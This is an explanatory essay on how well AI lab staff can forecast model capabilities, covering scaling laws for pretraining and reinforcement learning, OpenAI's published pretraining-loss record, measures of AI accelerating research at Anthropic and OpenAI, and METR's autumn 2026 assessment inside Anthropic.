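Changes in training data also make prediction harder. Lourie and colleagues (2026) relied on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but this holds only for models trained on the same data. Labs keep improving their data, so the relationship between loss and abilities that a lab measured on its last model may not apply to the next one. Lab staff at least know that the data has changed, which outsiders often don't.

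During pretraining, Microsoft AI tracks loss on nearly 40 private collections of text, including its own code and worked solutions to graduate-level problems. Coding gets half the weight in the total. The company mostly avoids test scores at this stage because they can depend on trivial things, such as whether a model puts its answer in a box. Loss on the company's own code is probably a better guide to usefulness than loss on general web text, but it doesn't measure how well a model does actual work.

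### Scaling reinforcement learning

Much of what makes a current model useful comes from RL, which the pretraining curve leaves out. Two models with similar pretraining compute can have quite different scores.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) looking for a comparable law for RL. They settled on a curve that flattens out:

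R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, and R0 is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling that the share approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1 and a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours, it solves 40% of the problems at that point, 47% after 20,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000.

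The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on a model with 8 billion parameters, then used it to predict the next 50,000. The results closely matched the prediction. In three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, the estimated ceiling varied by only about two percentage points.

Scaling experiments also show that different RL training methods have different performance ceilings, and that some methods that look better early on do worse later. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A lab could easily keep a detail like this secret, and an outsider who didn't know about it might mistake the limit of their own method for the limit of RL.

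However, the evidence is fairly narrow. The forecasts extended each run by a factor of about two or three, and the test problems were the same kind as the training problems, mainly mathematics. The researchers left RL for agents to future work.

Microsoft AI reports a different pattern, in which its model's scores rose roughly log-linearly over thousands of training steps, so each doubling of the training added about the same number of points. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta, too, described the gains from its RL as "smooth, predictable". But during Microsoft's longest rise in scores, training sometimes collapsed, and the researchers recovered by teaching a fresh copy of the model from the successful reasoning of earlier runs. They also switched to newer pretrained models and raised the maximum length of an answer from 8,000 tokens (fragments of text) to 128,000. The steady rise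 therefore partly reflects how good the team was at fixing and improving its methods, which is harder to extrapolate than the effect of compute.

A trend that looks straight may also be the early part of a curve that later flattens. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions held up well on mathematics but were less reliable on coding and planning.

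A lab that sees steady gains from RL can reasonably expect them to continue for another doubling of compute, but it probably can't tell where they will level off until it gets close to that point.

### Forecasting what agents can do

Most short timelines depend on agents that can work for days without help, and researchers have only recently started trying to predict agents' abilities early in training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes tests of six open-weight models that had been through pretraining but not RL. The models tried to fix real bugs from open-source software using a scaffold, a program that lets a model run commands and edit files. They fixed between 7% and 38% of the bugs with one scaffold, and between 4% and 39% with another. The models ranked similarly with both scaffolds, so a lab could get some idea of which pretrained model will make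 the better agent before paying for the rest of the training.

The researchers also ran each test several times. The strongest models solved many problems on every attempt, while weaker ones were less consistent but gained a lot from extra attempts. An employer would care about this difference, but a single average score doesn't show it.

*PACE* (2026) proposes estimating agent scores more cheaply from ordinary tests of skills such as planning, writing code and checking it. With either method, a lab could learn sooner how good its agent will be. But both methods need an existing model, so they can't replace a forecast of one that nobody has trained.

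### How far ahead a lab can see

A lab with hundreds of unpublished runs should be able to forecast its next model's loss accurately and its scores on familiar tests fairly well. It also knows which improvements are coming. By Microsoft AI's measure, the second version of its model design would have needed 69% more compute to match the fifth. Outsiders who see only finished products struggle to separate gains like this from the effect of more chips. Microsoft also used scaling-law estimates to help decide how large a computing cluster it needed.

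The pretraining curve could also predict models beyond the next one. If training compute grows threefold a year, a run two years after the next one will be nine times larger, which adds little to an extrapolation that already spans a factor of a thousand. But the lab probably won't be using the same methods by then.

A curve fitted to earlier models would have missed the gains that came with reasoning models in 2024, however many small training runs it was based on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends before and after these models appeared. On three of four measures of ability, they brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models of the older type. OpenAI's staff might have foreseen this because they knew about the new method, which is a different kind of private knowledge from scaling results.

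The three measures on which progress sped up mostly covered mathematics and programming, where RL is easier because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at each coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. So a lab's RL curves for mathematics may poorly predict performance on work that is harder to grade, such as managing a project or choosing a research question.

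To forecast a milestone like "AI does all the research engineering at this lab by 2029", an employee would have to predict loss from compute, test scores after RL from loss, and useful work from test scores, all while assuming that methods stay similar. The lab's unpublished runs help most with the first step and least with the last. A record of how often each generation of models completed the lab's own long projects would be more useful for this forecast. Some labs may have such a record, but it would cover only a few generations, and four or five data points only loosely constrain a curve with three unknown parameters.

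## The training-loss records published in late 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some insiders had been able to watch these numbers for years, so the two disclosures are a good test of how much outsiders can learn from a private record once they can read it.

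### What OpenAI published

Pachocki reported the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, meaning models after pretraining but before RL. OpenAI measured them all on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The record covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model.

Pretraining loss is also called log-perplexity. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Raising e to the negative of the loss gives the typical probability of a correct token, measured as a geometric average. The loss values below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

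| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

Pachocki thinks this number matters because most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and later training mostly harnesses it. He wants companies to adopt common safety limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He admitted that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The figures also make OpenAI look good, because the steepest improvement comes at the end.

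### The break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR two days after it came out, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

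The figure of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the range at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The estimate is sensitive to the fit because the earlier slope is close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.04 a year before the break, the same recent gains would be only a fourfold speed-up.

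The "slow trend" before 2026 also combines two different periods, a large drop in loss followed by a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the fitted line falls in more than three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and that pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3.

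Even so, the recent fall needs explaining. Under an ordinary scaling law, steady growth in compute produces smaller and smaller improvements. If compute triples every year and the exponent b is 0.10, the reducible loss shrinks by about 10% a year, which is a smaller amount each time. OpenAI's improvements grew instead, so unless the measurement is wrong, the company must have added compute unusually fast or found much better methods or data.

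### Did AI speed up the research?

One possibility is that AI systems have started to speed up pretraining research. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she already thought AI was accelerating research before she saw OpenAI's losses. She was responding to METR's investigation at Anthropic. Mowshowitz summarises that investigation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) as finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

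That evidence is about a different company, though, and about general ability instead of pretraining loss. The timing also makes AI a less likely cause of the break. The first models after the break came out in early 2026, so they relied largely on research from 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. And Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If he thinks the avalanche is still to come, it probably didn't cause the break in February 2026. AI may still have helped in smaller ways, such as writing code and running experiments, and it could account for more of the later gains than the early ones.

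### Was OpenAI catching up?

gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then got the benefit of two years' ordinary research all at once. OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier training runs had used. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when METR's line bends. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five to six months later, which left time to scale up again, since the largest runs usually take three or four months. He considers this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR's analysis should have included it.

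The plateau fits this explanation well, and so does the training loss of GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that GPT-4.5 had a similar loss to GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. If he is right, some of the recent improvement only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with a bigger model.

A rough calculation suggests that a two-year backlog could produce such a large fall. Suppose that b is 0.10 and the irreducible loss is 0.38, both invented numbers. A fall from 0.88 to 0.76, about what METR's line drops in nine months, would then take about 16 times as much effective compute (computing power, with better methods counted as extra). Aschenbrenner estimates that the field gains about tenfold a year, so two unused years would supply a hundredfold increase. But if the irreducible loss were 0.65, the same fall would take about 1,600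 times as much, more than a two-year backlog could supply. Outsiders would need OpenAI's actual scaling curve to do this calculation properly.

The companies' capability scores may show a parallel. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so a company's trend can bend sharply because it has adopted something a rival already had, without the whole field speeding up again.

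Catching up would matter much less for timelines than AI-assisted research, because a company can use up a backlog only once. If catching up caused the break, loss should soon fall more slowly again. If AI caused it, loss could keep falling at the new rate or even faster.

### Is the break an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the graph might come from how OpenAI measured loss. One of his objections is that recent models train on more code, so they would improve faster on a code test than in general. Labs do get real gains by changing their data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. But a gain from adding code might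 not carry over to biology or law.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this objection. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed when he switched between them. However, his data was broader than one company's codebase, and OpenAI might have changed its training mix more than open-weight developers did.

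Another concern is tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90. If a newer tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of about 0.95. OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its figures may not correct for this. An uncorrected switch could hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the plateau look flatter, but it couldn't explain why loss fell so quickly two years later.

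OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact but thinks it's possible. The break is probably real, but its exact size is less certain.

### Data that could settle it

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of time. If the newest models lie on the same curve as the old ones, OpenAI simply ran bigger training runs. If their losses are lower than the old curve predicts, better methods or data contributed. The plot would not show whether people or AI systems found those improvements.

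To answer that, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI discovered each improvement and how much compute it saved. Discoveries spread evenly over 2024 and 2025 would support gw's explanation, while a cluster in 2026, after agents had become much better, would support AI-assisted research as the explanation. OpenAI may well have such a record. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months and asks them to publish the data.

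The artefact explanation is easier to check. OpenAI could report loss on ordinary prose and scientific papers as well as code, and measure it per character so that the choice of tokenizer doesn't matter.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This gives some support to both main explanations. A backlog at OpenAI would explain the sharper break there, but not why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. The two companies used different datasets, so nobody can tell from the curves which has the better base model.

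### What loss leaves out

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but he has reservations about using it as a limit. According to Techkoll, he says large-scale RL at Anthropic greatly raised capability scores while barely changing loss. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the time before the next permitted run to find better ways to train.

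Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's index, as they appear to be, the difference equals well over a year of progress at the recent rate. Much of it came from RL, so someone at OpenAI who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed one of the largest advances of the period.

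Ivanov tried to estimate how much of recent progress doesn't show up in training loss. Among his open-weight models, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. That is about half (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall. He isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

In 2026, by contrast, loss started falling much faster, but neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching acceleration. In a note on December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens for longer reasoning. Better reasoning could have raised OpenAI's scores while loss was flat, and better pretraining could have contributed more of the gains later, so total progress would look steady. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation. Still, a forecaster who extrapolates capability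 scores has less reason to shorten a timeline than the sevenfold figure suggests.

### What outsiders could not have worked out

Outsiders had already heard that pretraining at OpenAI had stalled, they knew of Brockman's remark about Spud, and they could test each model when it came out. But they could not have worked out how much the loss had fallen. Anyone can measure loss on an open-weight base model, as Ivanov did, but OpenAI doesn't let outsiders measure it on its own base models. By METR's dating, the losses stayed private for about nine months after the break, longer than OpenAI kept GPT-4 from the public.

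An employee who saw the full record at the end of 2025 could still have drawn the wrong conclusion. It showed nearly three years of almost no progress in pretraining, which might have led them to expect AGI later, but losses started falling quickly soon afterward. Knowing future losses would not have been enough to predict capabilities either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation of transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 is now public, so outsiders can check it later.

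The public reaction was mostly about transparency and safety limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while, and Cotra hoped other companies would follow. Mowshowitz said the training losses should increase people's confidence that progress was accelerating, but he gave no new date. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, did shorten his timeline to the full automation of AI research, as he explained in *Updates from METR report* (2026), but he did so on November 12, ten days before OpenAI published its losses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had changed his mind, even though most of its best evidence was redacted.

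## Lab researchers' experience of AI speeding up their own work

Lab staff see training losses, which show what their research has produced, and they also see whether AI is making the research itself faster. A large speed-up could be strong evidence for short timelines because the gains may compound. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the present pace. If AI makes research 1.5 times faster after the first year and the pace then stays there, the lab will need three years. But if research becomes 1.5 times faster again after each further year's worth of progress, the four years' worth of progress will take 12, 8, 5 and 4 months, or about two and a half years. The gap widens quickly for more distant milestones. Staff who could tell early which of these was happening would have an advantage over outsiders, but they would first need to know how much faster they are already, and people are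 often bad at judging this.

### What "faster" can mean

A researcher who says that AI has made them four times faster could be talking about several different things.

| Quantity | Example of a measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Lines of code per person per day | Whether anyone needed the code |
| Time saved on a task | Hours to fix the same bug with and without AI | All the tasks that AI doesn't help with |
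| Output per researcher | Useful results per person per month | Whether there are enough chips to test more ideas |
| Overall pace of progress | Capability gained per year | Whether AI, extra chips or extra staff caused the gain |

Anthropic's figures from early 2026 on how much AI speeds up its work vary widely depending on what they measure. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that the company's contributors each produced 5.8 times as much code in the first quarter as in 2021 to 2024. In a March survey, the median employee estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. In April, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. All three could be accurate, but only the last estimates research acceleration, meaning how many times faster a lab makes AI progress with AI's help.

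### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known test of whether people can judge their own speed-up. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save them about 24% of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved about 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026).

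The slowdown result is out of date, because it came from much older models and many of the developers had little practice with AI coding tools. The size of their mistake is still informative. They thought tasks took about 0.8 times as long with AI as without it, but the true figure was about 1.19, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. With an error that large, a reported fourfold speed-up would really be about 2.7-fold, which is still a big change in how fast somebody works. Lab staff use AI agents much more than those developers did and may be better judges, but they also have reasons to think well of their company's product.

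METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would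 take him twenty.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time by 90% on two of them and by 10% on the rest. The average saving is 26%, but if the developer holds back the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving will be only 10%.

It had also become hard to say how long a task took, since some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models did materially speed developers up but that this kind of trial was no longer reliable. Outsiders therefore lost one of their best checks on self-reported speed-ups just as the speed-ups were probably becoming large. METR has also had trouble testing the models themselves, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*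 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes.

### What staff surveys can show

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. These answers are compatible because some of the work AI speeds up has little value. Someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, for example, when the dashboard might not have been worth building without AI.

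Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, heavy users at the company reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. In a March 2026 survey, the median was 4x. This suggests a rapid rise, but the two surveys may not be comparable because the earlier figure came only from heavy users.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used another staff survey to help argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed that argument in May and thought the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

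Anthropic used staff opinions as evidence that its model could not yet do their jobs, so a badly designed survey might have hidden a speed-up. The usual worry is the opposite, that lab staff exaggerate how much AI helps them. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could automate all of it, which Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

### Why faster coding may not mean much faster research

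Even a researcher who knows exactly how much time AI saves on coding can easily overestimate how much faster the whole job has become. A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, gives the answer:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

S is the speed-up of the whole job, f is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose coding is half the job (f = 0.5) and becomes eight times faster (s = 8). A 100-hour job now takes 6.25 hours of coding and 50 hours of other work, so the whole job is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the job would be only twice as fast.

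| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That part is 2 times faster | 8 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 16.8 |

Once AI has made coding much faster, further gains in coding speed add little to the overall speed of research. If coding is half of a researcher's job, going from 8 to 100 times faster coding raises the overall speedup only from 1.8 to 2.0 times, while speeding up 80% of the job eightfold raises it to 3.3 times. A lab employee who wants to forecast research acceleration should therefore pay most attention to whether AI is taking on new kinds of work, such as choosing experiments or interpreting results.

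Some evidence from 2026 suggested that AI wasn't yet doing much of the planning or judgment in research. Anthropic's April system card reported that most of the acceleration was in engineering rather than research judgment. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote, though every category of research work had grown since January. OpenAI expected the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and it warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agent use.

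### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

The companies keep records of what their agents do, so they don't have to rely on employees' impressions. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the humans did. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI text and code per month in June 2026 as in November 2025. That increase probably overstates the speedup, because the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much, and OpenAI's legal work presumably did not become 13 times faster.

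Success rates are more informative, and OpenAI published estimates of them in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models and serving them to users.

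OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The figures would understate the agents' improvement if researchers became more ambitious, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, but an agent that needs one correction in six hours can still save most of a day.

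The November report also included a hypothetical question that may reveal more than asking people how fast they are. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the best coding agents. If 40% is the most they would give up, they think 60 people with agents can do about as much as 100 without, so each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. This estimate is still an opinion, but it is much lower than the growth in code might suggest.

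Experiments per person are a closer measure of actual research than lines of code. At OpenAI, they reached a record in August 2026, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot. In November, Grendel1209 noted on LessWrong (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) that code per contributor at OpenAI had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 took this as evidence against a large AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are not far behind and should have similar effects. The argument has some force, but researchers with a fixed supply of chips might use AI to run better experiments rather than more.

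In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to measure how much of the company's research AI does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow types of task at the lowest level. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it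 fully autonomously.

The bottleneck formula shows that the 26% figure is a poor guide to how much faster employees work. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of employees' time and now take none, and nothing else changed, employees would be only about 1.35 times faster. If Claude also makes another 64% of the work 1.5 times faster, bringing the total it helps with to 90%, they would be 1.9 times faster. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on the work that people and Claude do together, but the index doesn't measure how much faster that work has become. The index also relies on Claude to rate its own contribution.

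Some of this speedup is visible from outside the labs. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than that engineer could have in 24 hours. But Codex is a product, and most of the code OpenAI's researchers write is private.

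### Kwa's argument from Anthropic's code

In July 2026, Kwa used the increase in code written by Anthropic's staff to try to estimate how much more research they were producing. By the second quarter of 2026, they were writing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa was giving his own estimate, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

The bottleneck formula assumes that research needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, which would have made this rise impossible. With coding as half the job, even instant coding would only double the amount of research, and therefore the amount of code. So staff must have changed the mix. Kwa assumes they did this sensibly, writing more code only when it was worth their time.

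He starts with a standard economic model called a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = q_n^β · q_o^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's output, q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

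Other models allow code to be a better or worse substitute for the rest of the work. Kwa found that this hardly changes the answer:

| How well code can replace other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

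If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would spend less of their day coding, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to write eight times as much code. That frees many hours for the rest of their work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code.

Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than code where mistakes are serious, which lowered the range to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5. He assumed that AI helps only with code, so the true figure could be higher.

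The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which is a guess. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The simple model gives 2.8, but it would give 1.9 if researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

Most replies discussed whether eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. AI often writes more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for this would lower Kwa's estimate to about two. He doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two, because Anthropic's output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was probably already writing most of the code.

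Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagreed, applied two modest corrections to the eightfold increase. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the increase shrinks to about 2.7 times, and the square root of that is only 1.6. Rush thought no single metric could fully show what was happening at this stage, and that Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one.

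Commenters on LessWrong questioned whether staff choose the work that is most useful for research. One suspected that most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code, which can help the business without advancing research, and that people write more code partly because their companies celebrate the amount. Another, who uses coding agents at work, said his team could now test product ideas much faster but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa himself admits that coding with AI can be fun, so people may do more of it than they should.

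Employees have an advantage over outsiders because they know what the new code is for. Anthropic could also check how staff divide their time, or ask a model to strip the useless lines from samples of old and new code. Outsiders would learn more from either check than from another count of lines.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

More productive researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers 2.8 times as productive and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.8 times faster. To double the pace, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive. The exponents are rough guesses, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic's staff could be more than twice as productive while the company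 truthfully reported that its progress was less than twice as fast.

Kwa guessed in July that Anthropic might reach a doubling within about a year. METR had already found a rough doubling there by November, but the range was 1.3x to 3x, according to Mowshowitz, and AI may not have caused all of the increase.

Staff can also credit AI with progress that came from more chips. If a lab's compute triples in a year, Greenblatt's rule implies that its research runs about 1.6 times faster even if AI provides no help. People who got both new chips and a better coding agent that year would find it hard to judge from experience alone how much each had helped.

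## What METR found when Anthropic let it in

In the autumn of 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to check how much the company's progress had sped up. This is the closest thing so far to an experiment on the value of private data. METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, and at least one prominent outsider had given a numerical estimate. METR then saw the internal evidence and published the part that Anthropic allowed.

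### How the assessment worked

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from AI. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and RL, figures on training compute and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it had to judge them from records and what staff said.

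METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

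METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. That risk might lead an evaluator to go easy on its host. METR's main finding was awkward for Anthropic, which had told the public in August that its speed-up was still less than twofold, but it also supported Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down.

### Twice the old rate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR isn't sure how far the conclusion extends to messier work.

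The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 times |
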